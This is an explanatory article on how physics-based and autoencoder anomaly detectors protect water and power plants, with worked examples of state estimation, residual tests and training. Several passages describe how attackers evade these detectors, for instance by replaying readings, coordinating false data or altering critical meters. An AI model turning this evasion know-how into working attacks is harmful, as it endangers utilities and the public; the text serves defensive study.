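# Autoencoder and physics-model anomaly detectors for industrial systems, and how well they withstand attack

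## How industrial plants are monitored and what an attacker can falsify

Anomaly detectors for industrial systems monitor the sensor readings of a power grid, water network or factory and raise an alarm when the readings become inconsistent with one another. Control engineers developed the underlying methods over several decades to catch broken equipment. Security researchers adopted them because an attacker who gets past a plant's passwords and firewalls can still be caught if the readings are physically implausible. For example, when a tank's inlet valve opens, the water level should rise. If the reported level stays flat, something is wrong with the valve, the sensor or the message carrying the reading.

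Two kinds of detector dominate the research. A physical-model detector compares readings with equations that describe the plant. A learned detector compares them with patterns in past data, often using an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress its input into a short code and rebuild the input from that code. Both work well against many random faults. It is much less clear how well either withstands an attacker who falsifies readings, and this depends heavily on what the attacker can access.

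### From the tank to the alarm

An industrial plant is a cyber-physical system, a physical process that computers run through sensors and actuators (pumps, valves, motors). In a water tank, for example, a level sensor turns the height of the water into an electrical signal and sends it to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that controls one part of the process. The PLC compares the level with preset thresholds and sends commands, such as to start a pump or close a valve. This loop is fast and involves no human. In the water treatment test plant used for experiments in *Survey and New Directions for Physics-Based Attack Detection in Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo et al., 2016), the field devices send their analogue readings to the PLC about every 80 milliseconds.

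The PLC then passes the reading to the supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system, which collects readings from all the PLCs and displays them on the operators' screens. A database called the historian stores them. So a plant has at least two networks: a field network between PLCs and their sensors and actuators, and a supervisory network between PLCs and the control room. Abshari and Sridhar (2025), in *Cyber-Physical Systems Security*, describe a common layout with further zones above these two networks, up to the company's offices, and note that links to office networks and the internet have given attackers more ways in.

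The detector usually sits at the far end of this chain and takes its data from SCADA or the historian, largely because this is convenient. Switches on the supervisory network can copy traffic to a monitor, and the values are fairly easy to extract. On the field network of their test plant, by contrast, Urbina and colleagues had to work out the format of a proprietary protocol with the help of the plant's electrical drawings. But by the time the water level reaches the detector, an attacker could have altered it at the sensor, in the PLC or on either of two networks.

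A detector compares the reading it receives with an expected reading and raises an alarm when the difference, called the residual, exceeds a threshold. Autoencoder and physics-model detectors differ in how they produce the expected reading.

Because water is conserved, the change in the tank's stored volume must equal inflow minus outflow, and a physical check tests whether the sensor readings agree. If the tank has a base of two square metres, takes in three cubic metres an hour and releases one, the level should rise by one metre in an hour. If the sensor shows a rise of 0.4 metres, the residual, or gap between the expected and reported rise, is 0.6 metres. In one experiment, Urbina and colleagues replaced a true level of 0.5 metres with a false one of 0.1 metres. No pump on the plant could remove that much water instantly, so the residual went far over the threshold.

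A learned check compares many readings together (the tank's level, the pump's state, the pressure on either side of the pump, the levels in other tanks) with readings from past days. It doesn't need the tank's area or the law of conservation. With an autoencoder, the residual is the reconstruction error, which is the difference between the input and its reconstruction, averaged over all the sensors. A level of 0.1 metres may be ordinary by itself, but the detector should flag it if, on past days, a level that low always came with a running pump and the pump is now off. Because the check measures only resemblance to past data, readings that imply water has vanished may not produce a large error if they look like past readings.

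*Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2020) studies a detector whose designers set the threshold at the 99.5th percentile of the average errors on normal training data, so about one normal training reading in 200 has an error above it. To reduce false alarms, the detector averages the error over several time steps before comparing it with the threshold.

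### Counting hits and false alarms

Suppose a detector monitors a plant for 1,000 hours, and an attack is under way during 100 of them. The counts below are invented for illustration.

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Hours under attack | 70 | 30 |
| Normal hours | 27 | 873 |

Recall is the share of attacked time steps that the detector flags, here 70 out of 100, or 0.70. The evasion rate is the share of attacked readings that raise no alarm, here 0.30. Recall and the evasion rate add up to one when both count the same readings. The false-alarm rate is the share of normal readings that raise an alarm, here 27 out of 900, or 3%. Precision is the share of alarms that are genuine, here 70 out of 97, or 0.72. F1 is twice the product of precision and recall, divided by their sum, here 0.71.

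Precision falls quickly when attacks are rare. With the same recall and false-alarm rate, a detector that runs for 10,000 hours, only ten of them under attack, will produce seven genuine alarms and about 300 false ones, a precision of roughly 2%. Test data usually contain far more attacks than a real plant would see, so a detector with a good F1 score in a paper may still raise more false alarms than control-room operators can tolerate.

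Accuracy, the share of all time steps that the detector classifies correctly, is an even worse guide. On data from a water distribution test bed, the detector that Erba and colleagues studied had an accuracy of 0.97 but a recall of 0.68, so it missed almost a third of the attacked time steps even before the researchers tried to hide the attacks.

Recall is also a flawed measure because it depends on which attacks the experimenter chose. Urbina and colleagues found that their detector caught all of a series of random attacks, but it would have caught none if they had scored it only on attacks they designed to stay under the threshold.

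### Two places where a false reading can enter

The first place is between the sensor and the controller, where a false level changes the process because the PLC acts on it. *A Dataset to Support Research in the Design of Secure Water Treatment* (Goh, Adepu and colleagues, 2017) describes an attack in which the researchers raised the reported level in one tank of their test plant to 1,100 millimetres for seven minutes. The PLC ran the pump as if the tank held too much water, and the real level sank below its low mark. Had the attack lasted longer, the pump could have run dry and been damaged.

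The second place an attacker can falsify a reading is between the controller and the monitor, on the supervisory network. The PLC still has the true level, so the false value changes only what the operators and the detector receive. It does no physical harm unless someone reacts to it, but an attacker can use it to hide harm that has another cause.

An attacker can falsify both the readings that reach a PLC and those that reach SCADA. *Battle of the Attack Detection Algorithms* (Taormina, Galelli and colleagues, 2018) describes a simulated attack in which the PLC that runs two pumps received a false tank level of 0.5 metres. Both pumps ran for 60 hours, and the tank filled to 6.5 metres and overflowed. The attacker separately altered the readings on their way to SCADA to disguise the rising level.

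Experimental results depend on whether researchers assume that the false reading reaches the controller or only the monitor. If it reaches the controller, the process responds, and the effects appear in flows and pressures that the attacker may not have touched, so the detector has more evidence to use. Testing this properly requires a running plant or a simulator, because every false reading alters the true readings that follow. If the false reading reaches only the monitor, researchers can edit a recording of an attack, which is far easier, and the detector then receives data from which they have deliberately removed evidence. A recall of 0.7 therefore does not represent the same performance in both settings.

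A hijacked PLC sits on both networks, so it can send harmful commands to the pumps while reporting to the control room that all is normal. Urbina and colleagues observe that a monitor on the supervisory network will miss this unless it gets independent data from other trusted controllers or sensors. They argue that a monitor on the field network can detect an attack on the sensor, the PLC or the actuator, provided the other two are trustworthy. If only the PLC or only the actuator is trustworthy, the attack can go completely undetected.

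Stuxnet, the malware that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, is the best-known real case of falsified readings. Langner (2013), in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, describes two versions, the earlier of which was designed to raise the gas pressure in the centrifuges. It recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor values and replayed them in a loop to the plant's control program, which passed them on to the operators' screens and any alarm software. The control program kept running, but the malware blocked its commands to the valves, so the false readings hid the attack without affecting the valves.

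The later version of Stuxnet changed the speed of the rotors, and accounts conflict on how it affected the reported values. Urbina and colleagues describe a hijacked controller that reported false values to the control centre. In Langner's analysis, the malware suspended the legitimate program, and the values in the controller's memory stopped updating. Rotor speed is constant in normal operation, so a frozen value would have looked right. Langner calls the belief that this version recorded and replayed data the most common technical misconception about Stuxnet.

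More recent attackers have succeeded with simpler methods. *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (FBI, 2026), an advisory by the FBI and six other US agencies, describes intrusions at government, water and energy facilities. The attackers reached PLCs exposed to the internet, manipulated the data on operators' displays and disabled shutdown and alarm logic, so equipment could enter an unsafe state without warning.

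### Types of attack and types of attacker

False data injection means changing readings so that the operator's estimate of the plant is wrong. The term is most common in work on power grids, where operators cannot measure everything they need, so they use state estimation to calculate the voltages and phase angles that best explain all the readings. A bad data detector then raises an alarm if the residual, the difference between the actual readings and those the estimate predicts, is too large. Engineers designed that test for random sensor faults, and an attacker who coordinates several false readings can evade it.

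Replay means reporting old, normal readings in place of current ones. In the simulated attacks of Taormina and colleagues, the replayed values came from the same hour one or two days earlier. Each replayed value is a genuine reading, so it can look normal on its own. But if the attacker can replace only some sensors' readings, old levels may be reported alongside current flows that don't match them.

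In a concealment attack, the attacker falsifies readings to hide ongoing physical tampering, for example by replaying old readings or calculating new false values. False data injection in a power grid may involve no tampering with equipment. In that case, the attacker's aim is to produce a wrong estimate of the grid's state, which operators may act on.

Comparing experiments also requires knowing what the attacker knows, which sensors they can read and which they can change. Erba and colleagues state all three. Their white-box attacker knows the detector's model, its current state and its exact thresholds. Their black-box attacker knows only that the detector relies on deep learning, and cannot test guesses on it because a bad guess might set off the alarm. This attacker may still understand the plant well after listening to its normal traffic for long enough. Both are adaptive attackers,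 meaning they shape the false readings with the detector in mind.

Their strongest attacker can read and change every signal, for instance from inside the SCADA system. A weaker one can read every signal but change only those of one substation. The weakest can read and change only that substation's signals. These limits are realistic for a water network, where a pumping station may be kilometres from the reservoir and have its own PLC of a different make.

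### The test beds

Taormina and colleagues list the lack of detailed data from attacks on real utilities as one of the field's main limitations. Most experiments therefore use a few purpose-built plants and simulations.

SWaT (Secure Water Treatment) is a small working treatment plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design (SUTD) that cleans about five gallons of water a minute in six stages. Its main dataset covers 51 sensors and actuators, recorded every second over seven days of normal operation and four days with attacks. Goh and colleagues count 36 attacks, but SUTD's page *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)* lists 41, so the share of attacks a detector is reported to catch depends on which list was used.

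WADI (Water Distribution) is a companion plant with reservoir and consumer tanks. According to SUTD's *Water Distribution (WaDi)*, the data come from 123 sensors and actuators over 14 days of normal operation and two days with 15 attacks. In 2019 the university issued a second version without the readings taken while the plant was unstable, so results on the two versions are not strictly comparable.

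BATADAL, short for Battle of the Attack Detection Algorithms, was a competition on simulated data from C-Town, a model of a real medium-sized water network with seven tanks and nine PLCs. Seven teams received hourly values of 43 signals. The data covered a year of normal operation, a development set with seven attacks, and a final test set with seven more. Some of the attacks already include concealment, so Erba and colleagues simulated them again without it before adding their own concealment.

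The IEEE grid models are standard descriptions of power networks, several of them simplified from parts of the American Midwestern grid of the 1960s. Each is named for its number of buses, the junctions where lines, generators and consumers meet, as in the 14-bus and 118-bus models. The models specify the network but include no recorded attacks, so each research group simulates its own readings, noise and falsifications. Two papers that use the same 118-bus model may therefore share little besides the network itself.

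## The case for checking readings against physical equations

The main argument for physical-model detectors is that an attacker can change a reading but not the physical law that relates it to other readings. Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, say that these "immutable laws of physics" set industrial control apart from ordinary computing. Someone who breaks into a payroll database can enter any salary without conflicting with a physical measurement, but when someone falsifies a power flow reading, the real current still runs past other meters.

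Suppose 100 megawatts arrive at a junction in a power grid and leave on two lines, 60 on one and 40 on the other. If an attacker changes the reading of 60 to 30, the readings no longer account for 30 of the megawatts that arrived. The attacker can restore the balance by raising the other outgoing reading to 70, but that line ends at another junction, where the flows must also add up and a second meter may report what arrives. Each correction may require another, so an attacker who controls only some of the meters will probably need to change a reading they don't control.

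Loops in the grid add further relations. In the simplified "DC" model, the power on a line is proportional to the difference in voltage phase angle between its two ends. These differences add up to zero around a closed loop because the loop ends where it began. The flows must therefore also add up to zero around the loop when each is multiplied by its line's reactance (a measure of how strongly the line opposes alternating current). *Cycle-Space Informed Detection of Autoencoded Blind False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) reports that, in simulations on grid models with 14 to 118 buses, adding these loop constraints separated normal readings from attacked ones better than purely data-driven detection did. The false readings came from attackers who had learned from data. This result supports using physical checks against attackers who lack the grid's equations, but an attacker who knows them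 may be able to satisfy every constraint.

### The grid test, step by step

Power grids have the most developed version of this check. Fred Schweppe introduced state estimation to power systems in 1968, and *Power system state estimation* (Zhu, 2013) calls it an essential part of almost every energy management system in the world. It was meant to cope with poor data. *Static state estimation in electric power systems* (Schweppe and Handschin, 1974) lists the problems as small random errors, uncertain parameters, failed meters or communication links, and wrong information about which circuit breakers are open.

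The grid has *m* readings, written together as z, which include power flows, power injections and voltage magnitudes. The unknown state x consists of the voltage magnitude and phase angle at every bus, except that one angle serves as the reference for the rest. The number of unknowns, *n*, is therefore twice the number of buses minus one, or 27 for the 14-bus model and 235 for the 118-bus model. The readings and the state are related by

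z = h(x) + e

The function h gives the reading each meter would show if it were perfect, for any state of the grid. It depends on which lines are connected, their electrical parameters and where the meters are, as *Topology-Transferable Detection of Deep-Learning False Data Injection Attacks Through Residual-Energy Separation* (2026) explains. The last term, e, represents the meters' random errors, which the standard model assumes are independent and normally distributed around zero, with a known standard deviation σᵢ for meter *i*.

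The operator has z and h, and wants x. With noisy meters and more readings than unknowns, no state will fit every reading exactly. (According to Kekatos, in *Power System State Estimation*, grids typically have 1.7 to 2.3 times as many readings as unknowns.) The estimator therefore looks for the state that minimises

J(x) = Σ [zᵢ − hᵢ(x)]² / σᵢ²

This method is weighted least squares. Dividing by σᵢ² gives precise meters more influence than noisy ones. If the noise is normal, the estimated state also makes the observed readings most probable, because the logarithm of a normal density is a constant minus half the squared, scaled error. Because h is nonlinear, the software replaces it with a linear approximation, solves the resulting problem, and repeats from the new estimate. This usually works well, although Kekatos notes that it can converge to a solution that is only locally optimal.

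J(x̂), the value of J at the estimated state, is the sum of the squares of the meters' scaled residuals. A large value means no state of the grid explains the readings well.

An unusual state need not raise J, however. Liu, Wu and Liu (2026) show in *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks* that near any given operating point, changes in the state drop out of the residual and only the errors remain. Demand during a record heatwave may be unlike anything in the historian, but the readings will pass if they fit the equations. Supporters of physical checks consider this a major advantage over detectors that depend on past data.

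The bad data detector needs a threshold for J. If the true state were known, the scaled errors would be *m* independent standard normal numbers, and the sum of their squares would follow a chi-squared distribution with *m* degrees of freedom. But the estimator adjusts *n* unknowns to make the residuals as small as possible, which absorbs part of the noise.

The *m* readings together form one point in *m*-dimensional space. The noise-free readings that the equations allow form an *n*-dimensional surface in that space, called the measurement manifold, which is almost flat near the estimate. After scaling, least squares finds the nearest point on this surface. The remaining difference is the part of the noise at right angles to the surface, and it has *m* − *n* dimensions. J is the squared length of this difference, so it follows a chi-squared distribution with *m* − *n* degrees of freedom and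 has an average of *m* − *n*.

A designer who accepts a false-alarm probability of 5% sets the threshold at the value that this distribution exceeds 5% of the time. This requires no examples of attacks or archived data from normal days. If the noise model holds, the designer knows the false-alarm rate before switching the detector on. A rate of 5% is common in textbooks but too high for a control room. Kekatos gives the interval between SCADA readings as four seconds, so testing every set would produce about 45 false alarms an hour. A lower rate requires a higher threshold, which lets larger false readings go undetected.

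### Three meters and one false reading

The smallest useful example has three meters that all measure the same quantity, with noise of standard deviation 1. There is one unknown, so *m* − *n* is 2 and the 5% threshold is 5.99. The least-squares estimate is the average of the three readings.

| Readings | Estimate | J | Threshold | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.0, 10.4, 9.6 | 10.0 | 0.32 | 5.99 | No |
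| 10.0, 10.4, 14.0 | 11.47 | 9.71 | 5.99 | Yes |
| 10.0, 10.4 (third meter removed) | 10.2 | 0.08 | 3.84 | No |

In the first row, the residuals are 0, 0.4 and −0.4, and their squares add up to 0.32. In the second, an attacker has changed the third reading to 14.0, which raises the average to 11.47. The two unaltered readings therefore also have sizeable residuals, −1.47 and −1.07, compared with 2.53 for the false one. The squares add up to about 9.7, and the detector raises an alarm.

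To find the bad reading, engineers divide each residual by its own standard deviation, which here is 0.82. (It is less than 1 because each meter pulls the average towards itself.) The results, called normalised residuals, are −1.80, −1.31 and 3.10, so the third meter stands out. *JuliaGrid* (2025) describes an open-source package for state estimation that uses this standard procedure. If the largest normalised residual reaches a threshold, the software removes that meter. The last row of the table shows the new estimate without the third meter, where the remaining readings agree.

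An alternative is to minimise the sum of the absolute residuals instead of their squares. With three meters, this gives the median, 10.4, which would be the same whether the false reading were 14 or 1,400. *JuliaGrid* describes this estimator as more robust but says it requires more computation.

The example also shows that the test can miss wrong readings. With the other two readings fixed at 10.0 and 10.4, the third can lie anywhere between about 7.2 and 13.2 without raising an alarm, and shifting all three by the same amount would leave J unchanged. With only two meters, the test could detect a disagreement but not which meter was wrong, and with only one it would never raise an alarm.

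On larger grids, a test of J can miss a false reading that would stand out in a test of its own meter, because J is a total over hundreds of meters. Suppose the 118-bus model has 470 readings, twice its number of unknowns. Noise alone then gives a J of about 235 on average, and the 5% threshold is about 272. In a typical scan, one false reading has to add around 37 to reach the threshold, which takes a normalised residual of about 6.

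The known false-alarm rate is also more sensitive to errors in the assumed meter noise when the grid is large. If every meter were 20% noisier than the designer assumed, J would rise by 44% on average. With three meters, the false-alarm rate would rise from 5% to about 12%, but with 470, almost every scan would raise an alarm. The formula is exact, but someone has to measure the noise carefully and recheck it as the meters age.

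### Predicting the next reading

The grid test treats each set of readings separately. In a tank or a chemical reactor, what happened a moment ago also limits what can happen now, and a detector can use this by predicting the next reading. The usual tool is the Kalman filter, a method for tracking a changing state from noisy measurements. Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, describe the version for linear systems:

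1. The filter takes its current estimate of the state and the commands sent to the actuators, and uses the plant's equations to predict the next state.
2. From that state it calculates the readings that the sensors should give.
3. The detector subtracts these from the readings that arrive, which gives the residual.
4. The filter moves its estimate part of the way towards the new readings and starts again.

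The variance of the residual is the sum of the variances of the prediction error and the sensor noise. Suppose the error in a tank's predicted level has a standard deviation of 3 mm and the sensor noise has a standard deviation of 4 mm. The residual's standard deviation is then √(9 + 16) = 5 mm. A residual of 15 mm is three standard deviations, so its square divided by the variance is 9, well over the 5% threshold of 3.84 for one sensor.

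With several sensors, the detector combines the residuals into one number, allowing for correlations between them. This number again follows a chi-squared distribution, now with one degree of freedom per sensor. No degrees of freedom are subtracted for the unknowns, because the filter's prediction is made before the new readings arrive and so isn't fitted to them. *Filtering Approaches for Dealing with Noise in Anomaly Detection* (Hashemi, Verdugo German and colleagues, 2019) gives the formula for the threshold that produces any desired false-alarm rate. It also proposes smoothing the residual first, since noise usually fluctuates faster than faults and many attacks do. Smoothing makes small, slow deviations easier to find but gives an attacker more freedom to add rapid ones.

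The guarantee depends on normally distributed noise, as it does in the grid. Murguia and Ruths suggest handling other noise by adding a filter to the model that turns normally distributed noise into the kind observed. But a linear filter keeps the noise normally distributed, so this can handle errors that are correlated over time but not, say, a sensor that occasionally jumps. *Plant Equivalent Controller Realizations for Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (Huisman, Lefeber and colleagues, 2025) avoids probabilities by assuming only that disturbances stay within known bounds. It sets the alarm limit wide enough to contain every residual that such disturbances could cause. While the bounds hold there should be no false alarms, but the limit must always allow for the worst case in ordinary operation.

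Qadeer, Murguia and colleagues tested prediction on two linked tanks of the SWaT plant in *Multistage Downstream Attack Detection in a Cyber Physical System*. In their model, water leaving the first tank enters the second, and an observer (a simpler relative of the Kalman filter) estimates both levels together. When they added one centimetre to the first tank's reported level, that tank's detector raised an alarm at once. The second tank's detector followed 17 seconds later, although they had not altered its sensor. They took this as proof that attacks in one stage can be detected in the next.

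The immediate alarm is convincing, but the later one is weaker evidence because it could be a false alarm. Qadeer and colleagues set the thresholds for a false-alarm rate of 2.5% but measured about 4%. If the detector ran once a second, a 4% rate would give a roughly even chance of at least one false alarm in any 17 seconds. The gap between 2.5% and 4% also indicates how closely the theory fits a real, fairly simple plant.

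### Checks that fit on one line

Many physical checks need no estimator. Engineers often call them invariants: relations, such as the water balance of a tank, that should hold whenever the plant is working normally. In the version Urbina and colleagues used for a SWaT tank, the valve and pump are each either on or off, so each flow is either zero or a constant. The researchers considered this model so accurate that they saw no need to test alternatives.

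The manufacturer's pump curve provides another check. It shows that, at a given speed, a pump adds less pressure as it moves more water. A high flow and a high pressure rise together may lie off the curve, even if each reading is ordinary by itself.

The controller's program is a third source of checks. The PLC for one stage of SWaT starts an acid pump when the pH rises above 7.05 and stops it when the pH falls below 6.95. If the historian shows a steady pH of 7.3 and an idle pump, something is wrong with the sensor, the PLC, the pump or one of the messages between them. Unlike the conservation of water, this rule was chosen by people, and an attacker who reprograms the PLC can change it.

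Physical effects can also expose a false report from an actuator. In one experiment, Urbina and colleagues kept the acid pump running after the PLC sent a stop command, while the pump's status messages showed it as off. The pH departed from the prediction, and a test that added up residuals over time detected the attack, but a test of one residual at a time did not.

Grid operators also run simple checks before the main estimate. Zhu mentions tests based on Kirchhoff's laws, which govern how currents and voltages add up in a circuit, and Kekatos mentions checks that each reading has a plausible sign and size.

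Besides catching forgeries, such checks are said to produce more useful alarms. An alarm such as "Tank 1 is rising faster than its inflow allows" directs an operator to one tank, one valve and a few sensors. The operator still has to find which of them is at fault, but has far less to search than after a high anomaly score for the whole plant. An engineer can also audit the check before trusting it, because the tank's area is on a drawing, the meter's accuracy is on its data sheet, and a colleague can confirm the arithmetic in a few minutes. This is a strong argument for using such checks in a plant where somebody has to justify each alarm that interrupts production, although it weakens as the model grows from one tank to thousands of equations.

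### What the equations cost and where they fail

Someone has to write these equations, and Leopold and colleagues warn in *Comparison of Design-Centric and Data-Centric Methods for Distributed Attack Detection* that invariants may be difficult to determine or take too much computation to use in real time. In the experiment described in *Using Process Invariants to Detect Cyber Attacks on a Water Treatment System*, researchers derived one invariant from one sub-process and coded it into the controller. They then launched three types of stealthy attack, some intended to make a tank overflow, and concluded that putting such checks into a working plant would be challenging, even though the test appears simple.

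This problem is worse at larger facilities. Urbina and colleagues recorded traffic at a large American water facility with more than 100 PLCs, most of which had between 200 and 600 registers (stored values). They fitted models that predict each continuously varying signal from its own past values, rather than writing equations for the facility.

Supporters reply that power grid operators already do most of the work, because they need a state estimate to run the grid, for example to check whether it could survive the loss of a line. Testing the residual then takes little extra work. In water plants, engineers can begin with the tanks and pumps where an attack would do most damage, and researchers have started using language models to draft the checks. The reply is less persuasive for processes with complicated chemistry. For the pH stage, Urbina and colleagues observed how quickly acid changed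 the reading and estimated the size and delay of the change. In their first model, the pH fell by 0.1 per time step, beginning 35 steps after the pump started. They later fitted more complex models to data, and the most complex nonlinear one limited hidden attacks best. Such a detector still has explicit equations, but its accuracy depends on the data used to fit them, much as a learned detector's does.

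A model may also be wrong, or become wrong when the plant changes. Zhu lists a correct map of the grid's connections as a "strong assumption" of state estimation. On 14 August 2003, the day of the blackout in the United States and Canada, a state estimator used by MISO, which helped coordinate the reliability of the Midwestern grid, could not assess the system for most of the three hours before 15:34. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Causes of the August 14th Blackout* attributes this to human error combined with the effects of losing a power line in Ohio.

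The usual reply is that a wrong model tends to increase the residuals, so the resulting false alarms reveal the error. Kekatos agrees that errors in the map of connections are easy to detect, but says they are hard to identify. Estimators can treat the state of each doubtful breaker as another unknown, since a closed breaker has equal voltages on both sides and an open one carries no current. But more unknowns leave fewer spare readings for catching false ones. Operators who receive too many false alarms may also raise the threshold or stop paying attention. Zhu notes that operators suspend the estimator during large disturbances, when the assumption of a nearly steady grid fails. An attack that causes such a disturbance could therefore remove the check when it is most needed.

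Physical checks also cover only what the plant measures. If no meter records the outflow from a tank, a leak and a false level can look the same. Grid engineers call a meter critical if the operator could no longer determine the full state without it. The estimator has nothing to compare such a meter with, so it fits the reading exactly and the residual is always zero, as with the single meter in the earlier example. An attacker can report any value there without changing J. Having more readings than unknowns overall does not prevent this, because the spare readings may all be in another part of the grid.

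Operators sometimes fill gaps with pseudo-measurements, such as scheduled generation or typical past demand. These allow the estimator to run, but they don't help much in detecting an attack because they don't measure what is happening now. Extra meters, such as phasor measurement units, are better. These units report GPS-synchronised measurements of voltage and current about 30 times a second. They also make the equations linear, so the estimator can't converge on a solution that is only locally optimal.

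The best reply to this objection is that engineers can find the gaps before anyone attacks. The algebra that produces the residuals also shows which meters are critical, and it requires only a map of the grid and the positions of the meters. A utility can then add a second meter where a false reading would do the most harm.

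## The case for learning normal behaviour from data

Finding weak meters in this way requires an accurate, current model, which many operators don't have. They usually do have years of readings in the historian, and supporters of learned detectors argue that those readings are enough to describe how the plant normally behaves.

*Efficient Cyber Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2019) and *Training Strategies for Autoencoder-based Detection of False Data Injection Attacks* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2020) both cite the difficulty of modelling complex systems as a reason to learn from data instead. Water utilities generally have data from normal operation, as *Deep-Learning Approach to the Detection and Localization of Cyber-Physical Attacks* (Taormina and Galelli, 2018) notes.

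Physical equations also permit much behaviour that a plant never shows. A town's water network could fill all its tanks at noon and drain them at night without violating the conservation of water, but an operator who had seen the opposite pattern every day for five years would want to know about the change. Kravchik and Shabtai point out that many attacks change a PLC's program without violating the plant's dynamics. Suppose an attacker reprograms a PLC so that a tank fills half a metre higher than usual before the pump stops. The inflow, outflow and level still agree, so a water balance won't raise an alarm, but a detector that has learned where the pump normally stops might. An engineer could add a check for that switching rule, but would have to do the same for every other rule worth protecting.

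In *Detection of False Data Injection Attacks Using the Autoencoder Approach*, Wang, Tindemans and colleagues (2020) prefer to train on normal operation only, rather than train a classifier on examples of both normal operation and attacks. Attacks are rare, utilities are reluctant to share data about them, and attackers change their methods, so a classifier may learn to detect only the attacks in its training data.

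### From readings to reconstruction error

The detector that Wang and colleagues built monitors a simulated version of the 118-bus grid. Each hour it takes 339 readings: 99 loads, 54 generator outputs and the power flows on 186 lines. It works as follows:

1. The encoder passes the readings through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds constants, and applies a curved function that squeezes the results into a fixed range. The layers become progressively smaller, down to 64 values.
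2. The encoder ends in the code, which has only 32 values.
3. The decoder, which is roughly a mirror image of the encoder, expands the code back into 339 numbers. These are the reconstructed readings.
4. The detector subtracts each reconstructed reading from the actual one, squares the differences and averages them.

If zᵢ is an actual reading and ẑᵢ its reconstruction, the reconstruction error is

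R = (1/339) Σ (zᵢ − ẑᵢ)²

At first the weights are arbitrary and the reconstructions are useless. The training software averages R over many normal readings, changes the weights slightly to reduce that average, and repeats. Wang and colleagues made 2,000 passes through 26,197 hours of data.

Detection depends on the code being short. With 339 code values, the network could learn to copy its input, and it would copy false readings just as well as true ones. With only 32, it has to exploit regularities in the readings. If three loads always rise and fall together, for example, one code value can represent all of them. When an attacker changes only one of the three, the code can't represent the combination, and the reconstruction is poor.

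A code can also be too short. In their companion study of training strategies, Wang and colleagues found that cutting the code from 32 values to 16 had little effect, but cutting it to 8 made the average error on normal readings about 20 times larger and worsened detection. Abrupt compression had a similar effect. A network whose layers shrank from 256 values to 64 and then 32 had about 25 times the error of one that went from 256 to 128 and then 32.

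The last step is to set the threshold. The designer runs the trained network on normal readings that it did not train on, sorts the errors and picks a high percentile. This doesn't require a formula for the noise or a data sheet for each meter, because the errors already include whatever noise the meters have. The companion study simulated 8,760 attacks that lowered the reported flow on one line by 10% and adjusted other readings to match. The choice of percentile had these effects:

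| Threshold, as a percentile of normal errors | Attacks detected | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 96th | 96.2% | 8.0% |
| 98th | 92.9% | 5.8% |
| 99th | 91.8% | 3.0% |
| 99.5th | 89.6% | 1.9% |
| 100th (the largest error) | 67.7% | 0% |

A threshold at the 99th percentile should produce false alarms on 1% of normal readings, but here it produced them on 3%. The test hours probably differed somewhat from the hours used to set the threshold. A percentile predicts the false-alarm rate only while the plant behaves as it did in those earlier hours, much as the chi-squared threshold predicts it only if the noise is as assumed.

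Each sensor has its own reconstruction error, so the detector can also help locate the problem. Wang and colleagues found that training had "sacrificed" a few measurements to reduce the average error, leaving them with much larger errors than the rest even on a normal reading. It is therefore safer to compare each sensor's error with its own usual error than to assume the problem is at the sensor with the largest error.

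### Learning how readings change over time

An autoencoder that takes one set of readings at a time has no information about their order. If a reported river level falls by a small amount every 15 minutes, each reading may look normal even though the steady decline looks abnormal. The simplest remedy is for the autoencoder to compress and reconstruct a whole window of readings, with a row for each time step and a column for each sensor, like the autoencoder that *Topological Data Analysis for High-Dimensional Dynamic Process Monitoring* (2026) describes.

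Recurrent networks process the window one step at a time and carry a memory forward. The most common type is the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which learns what to keep in that memory and what to discard. In *A Deep Learning Approach for False Data Injection Attacks Detection*, Giannubilo, Giorgeschi and colleagues (2025) applied an LSTM autoencoder to water levels on the Mincio River in Italy. The encoder turns a sequence of levels from several stations into one code, and the decoder reconstructs the sequence from that code. The team added synthetic attacks to the real data, including replayed levels and a gradual decline, which could cause a control system to open a dam too far. They report that the detector distinguished such attacks from genuine readings.

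Convolutional networks instead slide a small set of weights, called a filter, along the time axis. The same weights apply everywhere, so there are fewer to learn, and a filter that responds to a pump starting will do so whenever the pump starts. A convolutional network that Kravchik and Shabtai had proposed in earlier work detected 31 of the 36 attacks on SWaT. It predicts the next readings rather than reconstructing the current ones, so its residual resembles a Kalman filter's but comes from learned weights. Kampourakis, Gkioulos and Katsikas (2026) report in *Digital Twin Degradation* that such networks detected attacks better than LSTMs did, with less computation.

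Kravchik and Shabtai also trained networks on the frequencies in each signal. Slow attacks, which are hard to find in the readings themselves, show up clearly in the frequencies, but short attacks are difficult to detect this way.

A denoising autoencoder learns to reconstruct the original readings from versions with added noise, so copying the input no longer works. In a variational autoencoder, the encoder produces a probability distribution for the code, and the decoder works from a random sample of it. Training penalises both poor reconstructions and codes that stray from a standard normal distribution. The codes of normal readings therefore roughly follow a known distribution, which makes unusual codes easier to recognise.

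Other researchers try to learn which sensors affect each other. Zhang (2026), in *Graph Autoencoder for Process Monitoring*, represents the sensors as points in a network and keeps the links that remain stable when operating conditions change. The aim is to discard coincidental correlations, which may disappear when the plant changes its output or raw materials.

### The three meters again

Without the curved functions, an autoencoder is linear, and mathematicians can work out exactly what it learns. In *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, Baldi and Hornik (1989) proved that the squared error has a unique minimum, where the network does the same as principal component analysis (PCA), an older statistical method that finds the directions in which data vary most. The first component is the direction of greatest variation, and the second is the direction of greatest remaining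 variation at right angles to the first. A linear network with one code value learns the first component whatever the distribution of the data, as *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA* (2026) confirms.

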